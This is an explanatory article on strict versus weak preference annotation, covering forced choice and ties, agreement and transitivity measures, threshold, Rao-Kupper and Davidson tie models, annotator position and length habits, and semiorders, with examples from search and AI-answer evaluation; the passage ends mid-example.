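# Strict and weak preference annotation: how forced choice affects the consistency of human judgments

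## What is the difference between strict and weak preference annotation?

In preference annotation, a person, called the annotator, compares two items and records which one is better. Researchers use these judgments to evaluate search results, machine translations, compressed images and the answers of AI models, and AI developers also use them to train models. In strict preference annotation, or forced choice, the annotator must choose one item as better. In weak preference annotation, the annotator may also declare a tie.

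The main alternative to preference annotation is to grade each item on its own, which tends to give many good items the same grade. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) describes a search evaluation in which 55 passages earned the top grade for the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?". Side by side, the passages were plainly unequal, since one had a comprehensive list while another spent half its length explaining what iron is.

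Suppose an annotator sees two AI answers to that question. Answer A lists nine foods. Answer B lists the same nine in another order and adds a sentence about anemia. In the strict format, the screen has two buttons, "A is better" and "B is better". An annotator who finds the extra sentence useful presses B, and one who considers it padding presses A. An annotator who has no preference must also press one of them, and the record looks the same as if they had preferred that answer. The weak format adds a third button, "equally good", for this annotator.

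On the screen, strict and weak preference annotation differ by one answer option. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked paid online workers which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. The strict version had the answers "Document A is more relevant" and "Document B is more relevant", and the weak version added "Document A and B are equivalent".

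Recent evaluations of AI answers often offer more than three choices. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" for two equally good answers, or a fourth label for pairs that were both bad or impossible to judge. LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models, lets them vote for either answer, a tie, or neither, and tells them that they need not vote if unsure. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They chose that midpoint in 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept, or 18%. If they had been forced to choose between the two answers, all 148 judgments would have been recorded as preferences.

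An annotator may record a tie out of indifference (they have compared the items and find them equally good) or indecision (they cannot compare the items or have not made up their mind).

### Preference as a relation

Preference logic has exact definitions for all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes as its basic relation weak preference, written A ≽ B and read "A is at least as good as B". The other two relations follow from it:

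- Strict preference: A ≻ B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference: A ~ B if A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

An annotator can accept or reject each of the two "at least as good" statements, which makes four combinations.

| A at least as good as B? | B at least as good as A? | Relation | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A ≻ B | "A is better" |
| no | yes | B ≻ A | "B is better" |
| yes | yes | A ~ B | "equally good" (weak format only) |
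| no | no | none | no button in either format |

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) defines the two annotation formats in much the same way. In the strict format, the annotator chooses exactly one of two statements, "A is preferred to B" or "B is preferred to A". In the weak format, the annotator may choose both, which expresses equal preference. This definition works if "preferred" means "at least as good as" rather than its literal meaning, "better than", since nobody can find A better than B and B better than A. A tie is then the third row of the table.

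The terms "strict" and "weak" do not describe how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. An annotator may have an overwhelming preference when using the weak format or choose on a whim when using the strict one.

The fourth row concerns completeness, the assumption that for any two items at least one of the two statements holds. Amidei considers this a reasonable requirement for annotation, where the number of sentences to compare is finite. It can still fail when a person has not thought enough and would settle on one answer after reflection, or when reflection could lead to more than one answer. In the hardest cases, there is no common basis for comparing the items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

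Forced choice goes beyond completeness by ruling out the third row as well as the fourth, so the annotator has to answer as if no two items were ever equal. Amidei therefore describes the weak format as giving annotators more freedom, because they need not invent a preference where they have no clear one. Hui and Berberich add that ties are natural in search, since hundreds of documents are unlikely to have hundreds of different degrees of relevance. The two formats also lead to different kinds of ranking. If the judgments are consistent with one another, strict judgments give every item its own place, while weak judgments produce what Clarke and colleagues call a weak ordering, in which several items may share a place.

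Annotators with a tie button have to decide how large a difference must seem before it counts as a preference. Hui and Berberich concluded from their data that this decision threshold varies from judge to judge. Annotators without a tie button don't need a threshold, but when they have no preference, they may fall back on a tie-breaking habit, such as choosing the first answer or the longer one.

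### Two kinds of consistency, three ways to measure them

Consistency can mean inter-annotator agreement, where different annotators give the same answer to the same pair, or self-consistency, where one annotator's answers are compatible with each other or repeat over time. Neither is the same as accuracy, which requires an outside standard of the right answer. For example, two annotators who always prefer the longer text may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

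The plainest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators gave the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that this share can overstate reliability because some matches happen by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value points to systematic disagreement. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.)

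Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs with two buttons and agree on 70. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both pick the left-hand answer 70 times out of 100, chance agreement rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the same 70 matches give a kappa of 0.29. The correction for chance therefore depends on how often people press each button and on how many buttons there are. When ties are available, researchers may prefer to measure directional agreement, which is how often two annotators favor the same item when both state a preference.

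The standard check for self-consistency is test-retest reliability, which involves showing the same person the same pair again and seeing whether they make the same choice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that people often disagree with their own earlier judgments.

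Test-retest checks require a second round of work, and Amidei points out that annotators may be tired or careless by then. He proposes checking transitivity instead. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so preferring C to A is inconsistent. Researchers can check this using answers they already have, as long as the same annotator judged all three pairs by the same criterion. Someone who picks A over B and B over C for grammar, then C over A for fluency, has not contradicted themselves. In crowdsourcing, the three pairs usually go to different workers, as Hui and Berberich note, so a transitivity score there measures agreement between people more than any one person's self-consistency.

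For ties, transitivity means that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This is much harder to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the old example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar calls every neighbouring pair a tie, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The drinker has made no mistake. An ordering like this, in which differences below a fixed threshold count as ties, is called a semiorder, and its ties need not be transitive.

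Strict annotation rules out inconsistencies that come from chaining ties, because annotators cannot declare a tie. Amidei calculated that random choices also pass the transitivity test more often with two options than with three. Strict annotation therefore has an advantage on this test that does not depend on how well annotators judge.

### From Fechner's weights to AI leaderboards

The choice between the formats is older than experimental psychology as a discipline. In 1852 Hegelmaier published a study of how people perceive the length of lines, in which observers could answer "undecided". Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), began a series of experiments in 1855 in which people lifted two weights and said which was heavier. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability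 of Psychometric Functions*, recount that Fechner at first made his observers choose. He later discarded all the experiments he had run that way and allowed "undecided" answers from then on, convinced that this had "much greater advantages". In his analysis he counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong.

Most early psychophysicists followed him. The third answer fell out of use around the middle of the twentieth century with the arrival of signal detection theory, which models an observer as comparing a noisy inner impression with a cut-off. In this model, the felt difference between two weights always falls on one side of the cut-off or the other, so the observer always has an answer. Yet experimenters kept telling observers to guess when uncertain, which makes no sense if nobody is ever uncertain. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, who point out this contradiction, have a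 rival model that allows for indecision. They wrote in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017) that nobody had ever properly compared the three-answer format with forced choice.

Image-quality research adopted forced choice almost entirely. According to Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, a 2015 JPEG standard for testing compressed images prescribed it. The first team to apply the standard added an "undecided" option anyway, arguing that it would spare people stress and fatigue, but offered no experimental evidence.

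Search evaluation never settled on either format. Rorvig in 1990 and Carterette and colleagues in 2008 gave their judges two options, while Yao in 1995 proposed orderings with ties, and several later teams added a "same as" or "no preference" button. Hui and Berberich had the impression that the field regarded the two formats as interchangeable. The difference matters because researchers like to skip comparisons whose outcome they can infer by transitivity. Comparing every pair among 12 documents takes 66 judgments, and the number grows roughly with the square of the collection's size. Rorvig and Carterette's team had checked transitivity only for strict judgments, but others then assumed it for judgments with ties, where the coffee cup example suggests the assumption is least safe.

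AI evaluation inherited both formats and part of Fechner's scoring method. For example, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) scores a comparison between two AI models as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw.

Allowing ties can greatly affect measured consistency. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare ties. They gave the same answer in 44% of cases (with an interval of 30% to 58%, since the sample was small) but named opposite winners in only 10%. In the other 46%, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

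If the tie button is removed and everyone settles ties by tossing a coin, half of those mixed cases become agreements. Exact agreement ends up between 45% and 67%, depending on how many of the original matches were shared ties, and outright contradiction rises from 10% to between 33% and 55%. By the most common measure, the annotators now agree more, although nobody has looked at the ideas more carefully. Higher agreement under forced choice may therefore not mean that people's judgments are more consistent.

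## What do annotators do when they have no preference but must choose?

Annotators who have no preference but cannot mark a tie may follow a leaning too faint to count as a preference, choose at random, or use a tie-breaking habit. Each of these leaves a different pattern in the data, and some make annotators look more consistent than they are. Working out these patterns requires a model of when an annotator has no preference.

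### The threshold model

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by an amount d on some scale of quality. An annotator doesn't perceive this difference exactly, because attention wanders and one reading may bring out a flaw that another misses. The difference they perceive is

D = d + noise

The noise averages out to zero, and the usual assumption is that it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The annotator compares D with their decision threshold t:

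- If D is greater than t, they answer "A is better".
- If D is less than −t, they answer "B is better".
- If D is anywhere in between, they declare a tie.

The probability of a tie is therefore

P(tie) = Φ((t − d) / σ) − Φ((−t − d) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose a close pair has a true difference of 0.2, and the annotator has noise of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The annotator chooses A with probability 1 − Φ(0.3), or 38%, and B with probability Φ(−0.7), or 24%. The remaining 38% are ties. A more cautious annotator with a threshold of 1 would declare a tie 67% of the time, even if they perceived the answers just as well. The number of ties therefore depends on the annotator's threshold as well as on the answers.

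*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, contains an early version of this model. It argues that experimenters who prohibit ties in effect assume that judges can perceive every difference, however small.

If the model is right, ties should become rarer as the true difference grows. They did in a dot-counting experiment by Jenadeleh and colleagues, where "not sure" answers fell from 14% when two images differed by 2 dots to 6% when they differed by 40.

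The threshold itself is harder to measure. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, came close to measuring it in a study of 94 people who compared AI answers, some by reading them and others by listening. Participants rated both answers on a 100-point slider that hid the numbers, then chose one or declared a tie. Their two ratings differed by an average of 3 or 4 points when they declared a tie. When they chose a winner, the average gap was 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners, although both groups judged the same content.

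Listeners may have needed a smaller difference before choosing, or the flat synthetic voice may have made all the differences seem smaller. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between listeners and readers, which gives some support to the second explanation, though the statistical evidence for this reduction was weak. Under either explanation, a threshold set for text may not be right for speech.

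### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Rankings combine many such judgments, often with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a strength π, a positive number, and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. The model does not allow ties, so statisticians have extended it with a tie parameter, ν.

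In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write it, the probabilities are

P(A) = π_A / (π_A + ν π_B)

P(B) = π_B / (ν π_A + π_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) π_A π_B / ((π_A + ν π_B)(ν π_A + π_B))

This is the threshold model with noise that follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal). The difference d is now the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, and ν = e^t. When the threshold t is zero, ν is 1 and ties disappear. Glenn and David had published the version with normal noise in 1960, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts.

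Davidson (1970) used a different formula:

P(A) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with π_B in the numerator. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two models differ. Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences, so there must be a threshold. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of A over B to always equal π_A / π_B. He kept this axiom, which the Rao-Kupper model violates, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

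The tie parameter therefore has a different meaning in each model. For Rao and Kupper, it stands for the annotator's threshold. In Davidson's model, it describes how prevalent ties are, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) adds that different settings will call for different values. If two items are equally strong, the probability of a tie is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν / (ν + 2) under Davidson, so equal items tie half the time when ν is 3 and 2 respectively. With those values, an item twice as strong as its rival fares as follows:

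| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67% | none | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 40% | 46% | 14% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 34% | 49% | 17% | 2 to 1 |

In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie button takes away more than half of the votes for the weaker item but only 40% of the votes for the stronger one, A, so the remaining preferences are more one-sided. In Davidson's model, both items lose the same share. When the tie button is removed and the probabilities return to those of Bradley-Terry, Davidson's ties split 2 to 1 in favor of A, as the other votes do. Rao and Kupper's ties split only 58 to 42, because annotators who would have declared a tie had only a weak impression to go on.

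The choice between Davidson's model and Fechner's way of scoring undecided answers may not affect a ranking much. If every pair is compared the same number of times, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a score of two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). Fechner's method uses the same proportions.

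Neither model fits AI leaderboards well in its original form. When Ameli and colleagues applied them to votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of AI models, instead of using one value for all pairs, cut the error about a hundredfold.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that between 30% and 40% of the votes in three arena datasets were draws, but that the closeness of two AI models' ratings barely predicted them. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. This is stronger evidence against using ratings to predict ties than against the threshold model itself, because a rating is an average over many prompts, and two AI models with equal ratings can still give very unequal answers to a particular question.

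### Three ways to settle a tie

For the close pair described earlier, the annotator answers A 38% of the time, B 24% and "tie" 38%. Without a tie option, the annotator has to choose A or B in the cases that would have been ties.

An annotator who follows a faint leaning picks A whenever D is above zero, even if it is well below the threshold, so A wins Φ(0.2), or 58%, of the time. If the annotator tosses a fair coin to settle ties, A wins 57% of the time. An annotator who picks the first item in 70% of ties chooses A 65% of the time when A comes first and 49% when it comes second. The percentages are the same for an annotator who picks the longer answer in 70% of ties, with 65% when A is longer and 49% when it is shorter.

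| How the annotator settles ties | A wins when A comes first | A wins when A comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the faint leaning | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Picks the first item 70% of the time | 65% | 49% | 57% |
| Picks the longer item 70% of the time, A is longer | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Picks the longer item 70% of the time, B is longer | 49% | 49% | 49% |

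In this example, annotators who follow a leaning are almost impossible to tell apart from annotators who flip a coin. Inside the tie zone, the leaning favors A only 52% of the time, so an experimenter would need more than 20,000 judgments of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The leaning would matter more if the true difference were larger or the threshold were wider.

The position habit does more damage. A wins 65% of the time when it comes first. When it comes second, it wins only 49% of the time, so the worse answer wins slightly more often. If evaluators always put one AI model's answers first, that model gets an unfair advantage. Randomizing the order removes the advantage, since A then wins 57% of the time on average, the same as if annotators without a preference flipped a coin.

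Randomizing the order doesn't correct individual judgments, though. If two annotators both favor whichever item comes first, they will disagree on most ties when they see the items in opposite orders. Broukhim and colleagues say that in their data, balancing the order corrects the overall result but increases disagreement between individuals. They prefer numerical ratings because nobody can adjust a two-way choice for order afterward.

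Randomizing the order of answers does not reduce a habit of choosing the longer one, because its length is the same on either side of the screen. If one AI model usually writes longer answers, annotators with this habit will repeatedly favor it, and collecting more judgments will only make the wrong result look more certain. Evaluators have to vary the lengths or correct for them statistically.

### How strong are these habits in people?

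Many studies of position and length bias concern AI judges, but some recent ones also measured people.

Studies disagree on whether an answer's position affects people's choices. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) drew on more than 27,000 conversations with the answers in random order and found that people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second answer about 3 points higher out of 100, in both text and speech. The difference may be because their participants received the answers one after the other, while evaluators often show texts side by side.

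A 3-point effect hardly matters when two answers are 40 points apart, but it is about as large as the average gap between answers that the same participants called a tie. Without a tie button, it could therefore determine which answer they choose in many of those pairs.

Annotators can split evenly as a group even when individual annotators favor one position. In an experiment that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalyzed, three observers reported which of two presentations contained a faint pattern. One leaned toward one position, another toward the opposite one, and the third toward neither, so averaging their responses would hide most of the bias.

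Human annotators also tended to choose the longer answer in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. They did so in 60.2% of comparisons, and especially often when working in Hindi. This figure alone doesn't show that annotators choose longer answers out of habit, since those answers may simply be better.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested length more directly. They asked 51 practicing lawyers to compare AI-written legal work of three intended quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and did not allow ties. They deliberately kept the differences small enough to make the choices hard. The lawyers picked the better document 66.9% of the time, but the better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

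To separate the two, the researchers had the AI model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these reversed pairs. The excellent document won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 11 to 41 percentage points, but even an 11-point drop would be sizable.

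Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part Q that comes from everything except length and a part L that comes from length:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 7.0 points for Q and 13.3 for L, so about two-thirds of the excellent document's advantage was associated with its length. The researchers caution that this may not all be bias, because a longer legal analysis can contain more useful material and the rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker documents.

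These results also suggest roughly how often the lawyers had no preference. Reversing the lengths can only change the outcome of pairs decided by length. If length was only a tie-breaker and the rewriting changed nothing else, the lawyers had no preference in at least 27% of pairs. That is plausible, since arena voters declare draws at least that often.

The win rates in the original comparisons also fit this explanation. The better document won between 64% and 71% of the time whether it was longer by a few words or by thousands, with no clear trend. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, as people would if they used length to break ties. But because they had no tie button, nobody can check whether they had no preference or sincerely preferred the longer document.

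### Why a habit can make annotators look consistent

Habits also distort test-retest reliability. Suppose an annotator has no preference in 30% of pairs and gives the same answer every time for the rest. An experimenter then repeats every pair under forced choice.

If the annotator tosses a fair coin for the pairs without a preference, half of those choices will match by chance, so the repetition rate is 70% + 15% = 85%.

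Now suppose the annotator picks the first item in 80% of the pairs where they have no preference. If the order stays the same, they pick the first item both times in 64% of these pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the second item both times in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore repeat their choice in 68% of these pairs, and the overall rate rises to 90%. If the experimenter swaps the order, they repeat their choice only when they pick the item shown first one time and the item shown second the other time. This happens in 32% of these pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the overall rate falls to 80%.

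The annotator's judgment is the same in all three cases, but the bias raised measured consistency by 5 points or lowered it by 5, depending only on how the experimenter ordered the items in the second round. If the annotator always picked the first item when they had no preference, consistency would be 100% with the same order and 70% with the order swapped. If the experimenter swaps a random half of the pairs, the gains and losses cancel out, and the rate is 85% again.

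An equally strong length habit gives 90% in either order, so swapping the order would not reveal it. The same calculation applies to agreement between two annotators who share a length habit and have no preference on the same pairs.

The example simplifies real annotation in at least two ways. Annotators do not always repeat their genuine preferences, and some remember their earlier choices, which makes them more likely to repeat those choices regardless of judgment or habit.

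### The indecision model

In these examples, the tie rate and the strength of the habit were given, but a researcher who has only forced choices knows neither. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana built their indecision model to separate the two, and argue that this is impossible with forced-choice data.

Their model extends the threshold model. The thresholds for "first" and "second" need not be equally far from zero, so an observer may need less of a difference to report one than the other. The model also allows for occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong key. When observers have no way to report indecision, they guess, with a bias that the model includes as a separate quantity. Leaving slips aside,

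P(answers "first") = P(judges "first") + g × P(undecided)

where g is the probability that an undecided observer guesses "first". Forced choice records only the total on the left, which mixes real judgments with guesses.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the close pair under forced choice. Ana is the annotator from the table, who perceives an average difference of 0.2, has a threshold of 0.5 and picks the first item in 70% of ties. Ben perceives an average difference of 0.18 and always has a preference, but he chooses the first item unless the second seems better by more than 0.193. Both choose A 65% of the time when it comes first and 49% when it comes second, so no number of forced choices on this pair could distinguish them. A tie button would quickly distinguish them, because Ana would press it 38% of the time and Ben never would.

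García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested how much this matters with simulated observers whose true thresholds and perception they knew. They ran 2,000 simulations in each of several conditions, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order, and estimated the true values from the answers. With three possible answers, the estimates were close to the true values. With forced choice, they were less accurate, and the threshold estimates were very poor. Both formats used the same number of trials, so the improvement required no extra judgments. The simulated observers were built to follow the indecision model, so the result applies to real people only if they behave in roughly the same way.

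The researchers fitted the model to seven published data sets on how people perceive contrast, line length and sound. Statistical tests rejected it for only one of 20 sets of answers from individual observers. This is a modest test, because the model has many adjustable parameters and a version without indecision fitted forced-choice data almost as well. It is more telling that observers looking for a faint pattern rarely named the wrong presentation when they could say they were undecided. Under forced choice, they would have had to guess when undecided, and some of those guesses would have been wrong.

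The clearest demonstration is an experiment in which two observers compared the lengths of a vertical and a horizontal line. Earlier research had shown that orientation affects how long a line looks. Both observers did the task in both formats, with 100 trials for each combination of length and position. When they could report indecision, a model in which orientation made no difference fitted their answers very poorly, as it should. When they had to choose, the same wrong model fitted almost as well as the right one, provided that the researchers assumed some guessing. If they assumed that the observers were never undecided, the wrong model failed. Whether orientation seemed to affect perceived length therefore depended on an assumption about indecision that the forced-choice data could not test.

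These experiments involved a few people and simple stimuli, and comparing two essays is more complicated. But evaluators who rely on forced choices face the same ambiguity about length. If annotators pick the longer answer 60% of the time, they may value what the extra words add, or they may have no preference in many of the pairs and use length to break the tie.

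## How can consistency be compared when one format offers two answers and the other three?

Raw agreement is a poor basis for comparing the two formats, because annotators agree by chance more often when they have fewer answers to choose from. Two people who answer at random agree half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. At these rates, annotators who agree on 60% of pairs have a kappa of 0.2 in the strict format and 0.4 in the weak one.

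The figure of a third assumes that they press all three buttons equally often. Suppose instead that both annotators declare a tie in a share r of pairs and divide their other answers evenly between the two items. Chance agreement is then

P_e = r² + (1 − r)² / 2

The first term is the chance that both declare a tie, and the second is the chance that both pick the same item. For two annotators who agree on 70% of pairs, kappa varies as follows:

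| Tie rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in strict annotation) | 50% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.53 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 67% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.12 |

At moderate tie rates, the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa than it would under forced choice. When more than two-thirds of the answers are ties, it gives a lower kappa, because people who call almost everything a tie often agree by chance.

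### Amidei's transitivity test

Random answers can also be transitive by chance. Amidei scores each annotator with the kappa formula, where P_o is the share of triples (sets of three items) that the annotator judged transitively, and P_e is the share that random answers would judge transitively.

In the strict format, three pairs with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Two of them are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). The other six match the six ways to rank three items, so random answers are transitive 75% of the time.

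When ties are allowed, three comparisons can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns of answers. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) sorts them into seven types.

| Answers on the three pairs | Patterns | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| No ties, a ranking | 6 | yes |
| No ties, a circle | 2 | no |
| One tie, and both tied items beat the third | 3 | yes |
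| One tie, and both tied items lose to the third | 3 | yes |
| One tie, and the third item beats one tied item but loses to the other | 6 | no |
| Two ties and a preference | 6 | no |
| Three ties | 1 | yes |

Thirteen of the 27 patterns are transitive, or 48%.

Amidei illustrates his measure with three invented annotators who each judge three triples in the weak format. The last column below applies the same formula to the strict format.

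| Annotator | Transitive triples | Kappa, weak format | Kappa, strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.28 | −1.67 |

The second annotator does better than chance in the weak format and worse than chance in the strict one, with the same number of transitive triples. (Amidei gives 0.34 for this annotator, but his formula yields 0.36.)

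Amidei concludes that the 75% baseline makes his measure unsuitable for strict data. He adds that the difference in baselines could explain why Hui and Berberich found that strict judgments were transitive across workers but weak ones were not.

Kappa still works for strict data, but an annotator must pass more than three-quarters of the triples to score above zero, and each failure lowers kappa about twice as much as in the weak format. If one triple in ten fails, kappa is 0.6 in the strict format and 0.81 in the weak format.

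Someone who answers at random has a 42% chance of a perfect consistency score on three strict triples, compared with 11% on three weak ones. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 11 separate triples (33 comparisons) in the strict format and five (15 comparisons) in the weak format.

But researchers can test sets of more than three items. With n items, there are n! possible rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of strict answers. Random answers therefore form a ranking 38% of the time for four items (24 of 64 patterns), 12% for five (120 of 1,024) and 2.2% for six (720 of 32,768). Comparing every pair among six items takes 15 judgments, the same as five weak triples, and someone answering at random is about equally unlikely to pass either test. Amidei's objection is right about triples, but it doesn't rule out testing strict data for transitivity.

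Testing a whole set at once has its own drawback, since a single slip makes the annotator fail. An older measure by Kendall and Babington Smith, which Kułakowski builds on, gives partial credit:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

The largest possible number of circular triples is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Random answers make a quarter of all triples circular on average, so the average score for random answering is 0.75 with three items, 0.5 with five and 0.25 with ten, and it approaches zero as the set grows. A score of 0.75 is therefore no better than random answering for three items but well above it for ten.

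### Should ties be transitive?

Amidei's test counts two ties and a preference as a failure. The coffee drinker who could not taste one extra grain of sugar gave this pattern of answers without making a mistake.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built the theory of semiorders to allow for such ties.

In a semiorder with a fixed threshold, every item has a value u, and

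A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + t

where t is the threshold. If neither item beats the other, they tie. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives a theorem by Scott and Suppes that makes it possible to test for a semiorder without knowing anyone's values or threshold. For a finite set of items, such values exist exactly when the preferences obey three rules:

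- No item beats itself.
- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then for any item D, A beats D or D beats C.

Suppose three answers are worth 0, 0.4 and 0.8 to an annotator who perceives every difference exactly but calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. The annotator ties each neighbouring pair and prefers the third answer to the first. They would give the same judgments every time, yet fail Amidei's test. If ties were not allowed, the annotator would rank the three answers perfectly.

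How often a steady annotator fails depends on the threshold. If the items are spread evenly over a range of quality and the threshold is a fraction s of that range (at most half), the annotator calls a fraction 2s − s² of all pairs ties, and gives two ties and a preference in a fraction 3s² − 4s³ of all triples.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared Chinese paintings and could declare ties. Their individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and between 0.10% and 4.47% of their triples were intransitive. Under the formulas above, a perfectly steady annotator who tied 25.7% of pairs would have a threshold of about 14% of the range and would fail on 4.7% of triples, if two ties and a preference count as a failure. Even the worst expert score, 4.47%, may therefore not reflect any mistakes. Random answers with the same tie rates would fail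 on 25% to 46% of triples, so the experts were far from guessing.

A fairer test for weak annotation may be to accept any semiorder. For three items, this adds the six patterns with two ties and one preference to the 13 transitive patterns, so 19 of the 27 possible patterns pass. Random answers then pass 70% of the time, close to the 75% for strict annotation. For larger sets, *Semiorders on n elements*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 183 semiorders for four items and 2,371 for five, out of 729 and 59,049 possible patterns.

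| Items | Strict, no circles | Weak, ties must be transitive | Weak, any semiorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| 4 | 38% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.9% | 4% |

The semiorder test reduces the strict format's advantage but does not remove it, so comparing the formats still requires a correction for chance.

With four or more items, checking triples is no longer enough. In Kułakowski's example, A beats B, C beats D, and the other four pairs are ties. Every triple contains two ties and a preference, so he counts all four as inconsistent, the worst possible result. Without ties, at most two of the four triples can be circular. A semiorder allows each of these triples on its own, but not all of them together. Since A beats B and C beats D, u(A) − u(B) and u(C) − u(D) must add up to more than 2t. But A ties with D and C ties with B, so u(A) − u(D) and u(C) − u(B) add up to at most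 2t. Both sums equal u(A) + u(C) − u(B) − u(D), which can't be both more than 2t and at most 2t.

The semiorder test can be too lenient, because a careless annotator may also produce two ties and a preference. Instead of choosing between the tests, researchers can count each type of failure separately. A circle contradicts any threshold, and so does a triple in which A beats C and C beats B, but A and B tie. Showing the same pairs again would help tell whether two ties and a preference came from a steady threshold or a careless annotator.

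### Two annotators with different thresholds

Different thresholds for declaring a tie can also make two people seem to disagree when they never contradict each other. Suppose Carla and Dan judge the same 100 pairs. Carla is cautious and declares 50 ties. Dan declares 20, all on pairs that Carla also ties. Whenever both state a preference, they choose the same item.

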